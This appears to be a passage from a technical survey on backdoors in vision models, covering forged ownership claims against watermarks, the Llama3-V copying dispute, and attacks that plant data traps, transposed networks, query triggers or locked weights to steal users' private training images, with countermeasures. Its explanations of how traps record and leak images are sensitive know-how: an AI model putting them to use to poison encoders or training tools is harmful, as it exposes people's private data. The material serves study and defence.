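where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 100. The sum is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The expected number of hits is 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so 40 is ten standard deviations too high.

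This result rules out the 10% rate but not independent training. Suppose the trigger also affects independent models and gives each image a 35% chance of getting the target label. About 17% of independent models would then produce 40 or more hits. Sending 10,000 images would measure the suspect model's response more precisely, but the judge still wouldn't know how independent models respond.

The images are also unlikely to be independent. They all contain the same trigger, so a quirk that makes a model misread one will often make it misread many. Independent models will also differ in how strongly they respond to the trigger. As with ArmSSL, the relevant sample size is the number of independent models tested, not the number of images. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of false accusations is below 1% would require testing 299 models with no false accusations.

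In *SWAP*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that small p-values can accompany a wrong conclusion. They studied soft prompts, small sets of learned numbers that adapt CLIP to a task while its weights stay frozen. They trained two prompts by different methods on separate images from Caltech 101. A test called dataset inference wrongly identified each prompt as a copy of the other, with p-values of about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

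Both models contained the same CLIP encoder, which probably contributed to the mistake. Yang and colleagues also found that adversarial images made on plain CLIP often misled models with independently trained prompts. False claims are a particular risk with pre-trained vision models because many honest developers start from the same public encoder. A claimant could fit a trigger to that encoder and then accuse any of them. Controls for such a case should include models that other people built on the same encoder, as well as models trained from scratch.

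### Does a durable trigger make a worse mark?

Wang and colleagues designed TransTroj's trigger so that even a clean encoder places triggered images near the target class, a property they call pre-indistinguishability. This seems to help the trigger survive fine-tuning. But if the target class is dogs, for example, a pattern that resembles a dog to one encoder may also resemble a dog to others, since they recognise dogs too. A trigger that resembles its target class may therefore last longer but identify a particular model less well.

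An extreme case may be the clean ViTAEv2-B classifier in the Pre-trained Trojan tests by Liu and colleagues. It apparently labelled every image with a banana-textured trigger "banana", though that figure could be a misprint. The control models in the watermark studies give only mixed support. BLTO ties its trigger to features of its target class, and on ImageNet100 one unmarked model scored higher than the weakest marked one. But on CIFAR-10, unmarked models responded more to Noisy Alignment, whose marked images are two pictures joined together, than to BLTO.

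DeepTracer suggests how an owner might avoid the trade-off. Its tiled pictures use the task's own features but carry the label that an unmarked model finds least likely. Independent models gave them that label at most 7.6% of the time. EWE also ties its mark to the main task, and its highest rate on independent models ranged from 2% to 12% across three datasets. The problem therefore seems to come from a trigger's resemblance to the target class, and a mark can depend on the main task without that resemblance. Trying TransTroj's trigger on many models fine-tuned from clean encoders would test this directly.

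### Dated commitments

To make a dated commitment, an owner can combine their name, the model, the trigger images, the images' labels and a random number into one package, then publish its hash with a trusted date. The hash does not reveal the trigger, and the owner cannot later change the package without changing the hash. In a dispute, the owner reveals the package and the judge checks it. Boenisch notes that Adi and colleagues already had owners commit to their trigger images before embedding the mark.

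Dated registration stops a thief who adds a second mark, as long as the real owner registered first. It also stops a claimant who fits a trigger to someone else's registered model, because the claimant's date will be later, but it does not stop a claimant who registered the trigger in advance.

Dates help only if people record them. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp, and Li and colleagues say that dataset owners seldom use timestamps because of the cost and complexity. If no date is required, the claimant can forge triggers by fitting pictures directly to the accused model.

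### Triggers derived from a secret

Random labels protect innocent models only if the claimant drew them at random and did not adjust the pictures afterwards. A scheme can enforce part of this by computing the labels from a secret key with a fixed procedure. DAWN computes each wrong label from the key and the picture. It gives nearly identical pictures the same label, so that a thief cannot detect the mark by making tiny changes to a query.

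That tolerance helps a false claimant, who can compute the label first and then alter the picture until many models give that label. In tests by Liu and colleagues, more than 88% of the altered pictures kept their original key-derived label, and a claimant could discard the rest.

A stricter procedure would generate both the pictures and the labels from the secret, so the claimant could choose only the secret. The claimant could still try many secrets and keep the best, but in the binomial example, trying a billion would raise the chance of finding one with 40 hits to only about three in a million. This calculation requires a separate random label for each picture. If all the pictures shared one label, a claimant could search for a secret whose pictures naturally resemble that class. A random procedure also cannot produce an optimised trigger such as TransTroj's.

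### Control models and a neutral judge

The most direct check on triggers registered in advance is for a judge to train several independent models and reject any trigger that also identifies them as stolen. A claimant could use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models respond, then make a trigger that does not flag them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. The check also needs a dated commitment to the trigger, because a claimant who can query the accused model could make pictures that mislead only that model.

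Training control models is feasible for CIFAR-10 but would be very expensive for an encoder as large as CLIP. For an encoder of that size, a judge would probably have to use the few comparable ones that other organisations have published.

The judge could instead generate the trigger. For a watermark made of unrelated pictures, the judge chooses the pictures and labels and gives them to the owner to plant. Every owner then has to contact the judge before releasing a model, even though most will never have a dispute. With fingerprints, the owner can register only the model, and the judge generates the test pictures if a dispute arises. The judge cannot generate the trigger for DAWN, because its trigger pictures come from customers' queries.

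| Reply | New mark in a stolen copy | Trigger fitted to an existing model | Trigger registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated commitment | Stops it if the owner registered first | Stops it if the model was registered first | Does not stop it |
| Only the labels derived from a secret | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Pictures and labels derived from a secret | Does not stop it | Makes it much harder | Makes it much harder |
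| Check on independent models | Does not stop it | Does not stop it if the trigger spares other models | Stops it unless the claimant can probe the judge's models |
| Trigger generated by the judge | Does not stop it without a date | Stops it | Stops it |

A thief who adds a new mark to a stolen model can pass every check except the date, because the new trigger works on the stolen copy and not on independent models. Verifying ownership therefore requires both dated commitments and control models.

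Fan and colleagues proposed a different defense, which adds layers whose settings depend on both the network's weights and a secret passport. The model works normally with the right passport, but with a forged one its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to about 10%, the level of chance. Checking a passport requires access to the weights, and Liu and colleagues cite later work that constructed substitute passports without losing much accuracy.

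FIT-Print makes a fingerprint harder to fake by requiring it to match a registered 256-bit logo. The owner adjusts test pictures until the model's responses spell out the logo, and claims a suspect model if fewer than 31.6% of the bits are wrong. If an unrelated model's bits were like coin tosses, the chance of a match would be below one in a billion. But a false claimant chooses the pictures, so this assumption may not hold. Shao and colleagues found that optimising the pictures on independent models as well hardly changed the error rates on the models they wanted to claim.

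FIT-Print produced no false accusations in 144 comparisons with independent models, while two older fingerprinting methods did so in 30.6% and 39.6% of cases. But all the models compared were derived from only four source models, so the 144 results are far from statistically independent.

An innocent developer can also make a model harder to claim falsely by training it on adversarial pictures. In a CIFAR-10 test by Liu and colleagues, this reduced the false claimant's hit rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above their lenient threshold of 29% for the scheme with unrelated pictures. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

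### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

A public dispute in 2024 provides an example of stronger evidence of copying. On May 29, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. TechNode reports that the team claimed the model cost only $500 to train and could outperform OpenAI's GPT-4V. A user named pzc163 then accused the team on Hugging Face of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

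The two models' code and configuration differed only in formatting and variable names, and Llama3-V used the same special tokens that the Chinese team had added to its model. The Chinese team reported in the same discussion that Llama3-V's weights ran with MiniCPM's code once someone renamed the parameters. Adding noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

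The most distinctive evidence came from ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo slips between 475 and 221 BC. The Chinese team had scanned and labelled images of these characters for training but had not published them. On 1,000 of the images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave the same answer 87% of the time. No other pair of models in the comparison gave any matching answers.

The errors matched as well. Llama3-V misread 236 characters and MiniCPM misread 194, with an overlap of 182. Unrelated errors would be expected to overlap on about 46. Difficult characters could raise the overlap for any two models that read the script, but they would not explain many identical wrong answers. If the 182 are images that both models misread, both were right on 752, and the 87% agreement implies that they gave the same wrong answer about 118 times.

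The other models apparently could not read the script at all, so the comparison does not show how often two models that had learned the script independently would make the same mistakes. But the training images were private, and a leak of those images would not explain the matching code and weights.

Two of Llama3-V's three authors apologised and withdrew the model. They said that the third had written the code and that they had failed to check its originality. According to the South China Morning Post, they admitted that Llama3-V's architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's.

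The model's ability to read the bamboo characters served as an unplanned signature. It was not a backdoor, because the Chinese team had trained the model to read the characters correctly and had not planted a trigger or a false answer. The signature was useful because the data was private and the skill was rare. The code and weights also gave separate evidence of copying.

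## Backdoors that steal the user's training data

An attacker can prepare an encoder, or the code that trains it, so that the finished model stores some of the user's private images, such as medical scans or photographs of employees. The attacker's goal is to obtain these images, whereas the backdoors described so far let an attacker control a model's answers or let an owner recognise a copy. The model must still work well, because poor predictions would make the user suspicious.

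These attacks steal the user's training images rather than the weights of the user's model, and several work only if the attacker can already read those weights. The attacker may want the images for their content or to train a rival model.

### What the attacker compromises

In two of the attacks, the attacker publishes altered weights. Feng and Tramèr (*Privacy Backdoors*, 2024) showed how such weights can record individual training images. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, in a separate 2024 paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, altered weights to make it easier to tell whether a known image was in the user's training set.

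An attacker who compromises the training code has much more power, because the user runs that code on their private images. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes GradLock, a method hidden in open-source training tools.

An insider can do the same without deceiving the person who runs the training. Some platforms let researchers train models on confidential medical scans but take away only the finished model. An insider can smuggle the scans out inside that model. *Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023) and *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) present attacks that work for an insider or through compromised code.

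| Attack | What the attacker compromises | Access needed afterwards | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | Published weights | The fine-tuned weights | Dozens of training examples |
| Altered CLIP (Wen and colleagues) | Published weights | Confidence scores | Whether a known image was in the training set |
| Transpose Attack | Training code or an insider's run | The trained weights | Up to 60,000 small images |
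| Memory Backdoor | Training code or an insider's run | Queries | Up to several thousand images |
| GradLock | Training code | The trained weights | About 100 nearly exact images |

### Data traps

Feng and Tramèr edit a pre-trained network's weights by hand to add units they call data traps. Each trap computes

h = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is an image written as a list of pixel values, and w and b are weights. The attacker chooses w and b so that only a few of the user's images make h positive. When one of them does, a fine-tuning step changes the weights as follows:

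change in w = −ηg x

change in b = −ηg.

Here η is the step size and g is the rate at which the loss rises with h. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the user's image.

Suppose an image has three pixels, with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and ηg is 2. The step changes w by (−0.4, −1.8, −1.0) and b by −2. The attacker knows the original weights, so they can compute both changes from the fine-tuned model and recover the pixels by dividing the change in w by the change in b.

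Researchers had already used this division to attack federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send their updates to a server. A malicious server can read each update as it arrives, but the publisher of an encoder sees only the final weights, after thousands of updates. If later images also activated the trap, their pixels would mix with those of the first image, so the trap has to record one image and then stop changing for the rest of training.

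Feng and Tramèr designed the trap so that recording an image also switches it off. After it records an image x̂, its value for any other image x, before the cut-off at zero, becomes

(w·x + b) − ηg(x̂·x + 1).

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the last bracket is at least 1, and in the example the value falls by at least 2 for every image. If no image gave a value above 0.5 before, none can activate the trap now. The trap then outputs zero and receives no gradient, so its weights keep the recorded image.

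For this to work, g must be large and positive. The attacker connects the trap to the model's output through a very large weight, so an image that activates the trap gets an essentially random label. If the label is wrong, g is positive and the trap closes, but if it is right, g is negative, the trap opens wider and later images spoil the recording. With C classes, the label is right with a probability of about 1/C. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 had 64 traps, so about six would fail this way. Most of the recovered images that Feng and Tramèr show from this network look identical to the originals.

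A trap that activates on too many images may record two from the same batch and mix them, while one that activates on too few may record nothing. The researchers used the user's own images to set each trap's sensitivity so that about ten of those images could activate it. A real attacker would have to estimate the right sensitivity from similar public images, but a rough estimate may be enough because the workable range is wide.

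### Whole images from a vision transformer

ViT-B/32, a standard vision transformer, cuts each picture into 49 patches and turns each patch into its own vector, so simple traps would record single patches from many pictures. To capture a whole picture, Feng and Tramèr alter an early layer so that it computes a code from the average of the picture's patches and adds that code to every patch. They then build a group of 49 traps, one for each patch position, that respond to similar codes.

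To make space for the traps, the researchers removed four of the network's 12 blocks and 320 of its 768 features, retrained what remained on ImageNet, and then added the traps. After a simulated user fine-tuned the result on Caltech 101, the researchers recovered recognisable greyscale pictures, with some patches too bright or too dark. They recovered dozens of training examples across this model, the small network and the language model BERT.

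The attack lowers the model's accuracy. On Caltech 101, the original ViT-B/32 reached 95.0%, the smaller version without traps 91.3% and the version with traps 82.6%. Anyone who had fine-tuned the original model on a similar task would probably notice the 12-point gap. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting from a larger model. Traps that fail to close can ruin the model, so they report only runs in which it kept working and assume that a user would retry a failed run with other settings.

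The test results also depend on how the user trains. The simulated user updated every weight with plain gradient descent and used a much higher learning rate for the encoder than for the head, whereas many users do the opposite. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's change separately, so the simple division would probably fail. Freezing the encoder, which helps BadEncoder, should stop these traps completely, because they can record an image only if their weights change. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA for future work.

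An attacker who is content with fragments can use simpler traps that record single patches, potentially from thousands of pictures. In a test on pet photographs, some of the recovered patches clearly showed dogs' faces.

### Recovery without the weights

An attacker with only black-box access must first work out the trap's weights, w, from the model's outputs. The trap affects the output through a very large weight, so the output changes abruptly when the trap starts to respond. The attacker sends inputs in which every pixel except the first is zero, and finds the value c of the first pixel at which the output changes abruptly. At that value, w₁c + b = 0, where b is the trap's bias, so w₁ = −b/c. Repeating this for every pixel gives w up to a constant factor, and the recorded image dominates w.

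Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 image this way with fewer than 10,000 queries, but only from a small fully connected network. The attacker also has to send values outside the range that pixels can have, because a closed trap does not respond to any normal picture. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would block such queries.

### What the traps showed about differential privacy

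Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let M(D) be the model that a randomised training method produces from dataset D, and let D′ be a dataset that differs from D in one example. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total.

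The mathematical guarantee of differential privacy covers a worst case in which one example alone affects a particular weight and the attacker sees every update. Real attackers usually see only the finished model, so many developers assumed that much less would leak in practice, and some accepted values of ε above 8.

Feng and Tramèr built the first part of this worst case by giving a network a unit that responds to only one chosen image, so the unit's weights change only if the user trains on that image. The attacker sends the image to the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the outputs. Without added noise, the comparison shows with certainty whether the image was in the training set.

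They then calculated how much would leak under DP-SGD, using small CIFAR-10 classifiers with frozen convolutional layers. The attacker could demonstrate a privacy loss of 64% to 73% of the guaranteed ε, or about 5.8 for an ε of 8. The researchers call this nearly tight, which is generous because ε is an exponent, and e^8 is about 3,000 while e^5.8 is about 330. Still, a result that is hundreds of times more likely if a supposedly private image was in the training data is strong evidence that it was there.

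The guarantee held, but if the encoder comes from an untrusted source, it is unsafe to choose a large ε and trust that real attackers will fall far short of the bound.

### Making membership easier to infer

Membership inference is possible with ordinary models because a network usually has a lower loss on images it was trained on. Wen and colleagues widen this gap before the user starts. They take a clean CLIP model and train it further to minimise

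α × (average loss on ordinary images) − (1 − α) × (average loss on target images),

where α sets the balance. The minus sign makes the model unusually bad at the target images. If the user later fine-tunes on one of them, its loss falls sharply, while the loss on the other targets stays high.

The attacker must already have the target images, so this attack cannot recover unknown ones, but it can reveal that a particular patient's scan was in a hospital's training set. A data owner could also use it to check whether someone had trained on proprietary images.

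Wen and colleagues chose 1,000 target images and fine-tuned the model on a random half of the dataset. The table gives the share of targets in the training set that the attacker identified, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the targets outside it.

| Dataset | Identified, clean CLIP | Identified, altered CLIP | Final accuracy, clean CLIP | Final accuracy, altered CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
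| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% | 96.16% | 95.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 84.37% | 83.43% |
| ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% | 74.95% | 74.79% |

A user would hardly notice the loss of accuracy. This attack works even when the encoder is frozen, which should stop data traps. When only a classification layer was trained on ImageNet, the share identified still rose from 2.4% to 32.4%, although accuracy fell by about three points.

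A positive result is less reliable when fewer of the candidates were in the training set. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were, an attacker with the ImageNet rates would correctly identify about 50 and wrongly flag 99 others.

In related work on language models, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) backdoored a model, then recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries through black-box access to a fine-tuned version of it (*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*).

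### Running a classifier backwards

In the Transpose Attack, the attacker trains a network to classify images when run forwards and, using the same weights, to turn a code number into a stored training image when run backwards. The network can run backwards because a layer that multiplies 1,000 numbers by a matrix to get 10 can also turn 10 numbers into 1,000 by multiplying them by the transposed matrix.

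The malicious code alternates between the two jobs during training. One step improves the classification of ordinary images. The next runs the network f backwards, as f′, and reduces

average of ‖f′(code for image i of class c) − that image‖².

The codes follow a fixed rule, so the attacker can later request the 15th image of a particular class, for example, without keeping a list. Amit and colleagues use a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. The numbers 15 and 16 are 01000 and 11000 in Gray code, whereas in ordinary binary they are 01111 and 10000, which differ in all five digits. A second part of the code keeps images of the same class close together, which helps the network store what they have in common.

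A fully connected network stored all 60,000 training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Vision transformers stored at least 5,000 recognisable CIFAR-10 images and about 21,000 photographs of 800 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They could store more faces than CIFAR-10 images, probably because the faces have much in common.

Amit and colleagues also trained new models on the stolen copies and compared them with models trained on the originals.

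| Images used | Accuracy with originals | Accuracy with stolen copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 from MNIST | 98.44% | 98.19% |
| 2,048 from CIFAR-10 | 66.44% | 63.85% |
| 4,096 from CIFAR-10 | 78.53% | 61.19% |
| About 21,000 from CelebA | 65.63% | 64.33% |

When the network had to store twice as many CIFAR-10 images, the stolen copies were lower in quality and therefore less useful. Someone who wants to train a rival model would therefore do better to steal fewer images at a time. At 2,048 images per model, a thief would need to steal from 25 models to get all of CIFAR-10. A rival trained on the images from a single theft reaches 64% accuracy, far below the 95% that a classifier trained on the full dataset can reach.

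### Stealing images through queries

In the Transpose Attack, the attacker needs the model's weights, because a service does not let customers run its model backwards. Luzon and colleagues' Memory Backdoor removes this requirement by returning the images through the classifier's normal output. A classifier with 100 classes returns 100 scores per query, enough for a patch of 10 × 10 pixels in one colour channel. A small image made of nine patches in each of three colour channels therefore takes 27 queries.

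The trigger is an artificial image whose pattern specifies which class, picture, patch and colour to return. Compromised code trains the model to output the right patch for each trigger, alongside its ordinary training. Triggers for pictures the model never stored return noise, so the attacker can tell where the collection ends and has some assurance that the recovered images are real.

Luzon and colleagues recovered 5,000 CIFAR-100 images from a vision transformer with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.915 out of 1. This would take 135,000 queries, or $135 at the price Sha and colleagues assumed for model extraction. The classifier's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.2%, which an experienced developer might notice. Storing only 2,000 images improved the quality of the recovered images but left accuracy at 61.9%.

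Convolutional networks stored far fewer images. One stored 200 with an SSIM of 0.719, and another stored 100 with an SSIM of 0.827. A segmentation model was much more vulnerable because its output is the size of an image, so the attacker does not need small patches. The researchers extracted an entire set of about 3,000 brain MRI images from it, and its segmentation score fell by only 4.2%.

Luzon and colleagues suggest that a data owner could use the same method to prove that someone had trained on their images without permission. A recovered private picture would be more convincing evidence than a wrong label. However, all their vision tests used compromised training code, which a data owner does not control. Ordinary class labels provide no way to train a classifier to output a patch, so planting this mark through an image dataset alone looks difficult.

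### Writing images into locked weights

GradLock, from July 2026, does not train the network to remember anything. The compromised tool copies pixel values into some of the classifier's weights before training begins, scaled down by a constant α:

w = αx.

It then blocks all updates to those weights, while the rest of the network learns to compensate for them. A formula determines their positions, so the attacker can find them in the finished model and divide by α to recover x.

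Kim and colleagues used GradLock to store 100 images of 64 × 64 pixels in each of several networks and recovered them almost exactly, with an SSIM of 1.000, in less than a second. The default setting had room for about 146 images, with negligible loss of accuracy. GradLock stores far fewer images than the Transpose Attack but at much higher quality.

The tool must supply a fairly large classification head. A standard ResNet-18 for ten classes has about 5,000 weights in its last layer, while a single 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values. Narrow heads with several layers reduced accuracy by more than seven points in some cases.

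The paper argues that the altered weights are hard to spot statistically. This is plausible for MNIST and CelebA, but on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the standard deviation of the weights fell from 0.214 to 0.106. An inspector who knew the normal spread of weights in such a model could notice the drop.

Kim and colleagues gave the malicious code to 30 software students with little deep learning experience to see whether they would notice it. Only one identified it, with the help of an AI code-review tool. The other figures are inconsistent, because 16.7% of the students tried to inspect the code but 93.3% supposedly ran it without modifying or examining it. The study supports the claim that beginners trust convenient tools, but it does not show how professional developers would behave.

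Compromised training software can leak other secrets too, such as the training settings that Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) extract in *(A)iSpy*.

### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | Tested against | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ε in DP-SGD | A unit that responds to one image | Lower limit on what can leak | Accuracy of 36.4% at ε = 1, against 42.0% at ε = 3 |
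| Random noise added to the weights | Transpose Attack | Enough noise destroys the images | Severe loss of accuracy |
| Further fine-tuning | Transpose Attack | Works only for convolutional networks | Wrong settings can harm the model |
| Penalty on large weights | Transpose Attack | Works only on MNIST | A strong enough penalty harms classification |
| Searching for images in the reversed network | Transpose Attack | AUROC of 0.95 to 1.0 | Extra computing and software that can reverse any network |
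| Checking the entropy of inputs or outputs | Memory Backdoor | Near-perfect detection | Cheap, but new triggers may evade it |
| Lower precision, pruning or fine-tuning | GradLock | Images remain recognisable | Does not stop the attack |

The search method looks for a code that makes the reversed network produce something like the average training image. This is easy only if the network has stored many images. Amit and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of network. It would probably miss an attacker who stored only a few images.

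Adding a little noise to the weights stops older methods that hide data in their least significant digits. The Transpose Attack is much more resistant because the images depend on the weights as a whole. GradLock also survives small changes because it stores pixels in the more significant digits. When Kim and colleagues removed 30% of the weights, the images lost some colour, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning then added visible noise. They judged these results mainly from example images. They suggested rearranging the weights to break the formula that locates the images, but did not test this.

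A user can also limit what outsiders receive. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private blocks the Transpose Attack, GradLock and data traps in large models. Memory Backdoor and membership inference don't need the weights, but they do need detailed scores, so a service could return just the top label. Returning only the highest few scores may not be enough. When Wen and colleagues limited a language model's output to its five highest probabilities, they still identified 45% of training examples, down from 87%.

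Reading the training code before running it is the most direct defence against compromised tools, but Amit and colleagues point out that this takes time and skill, and an attacker can disguise the code. Reading the code also does not help when the fault is in downloaded weights. For those, Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums and that users insist on them.
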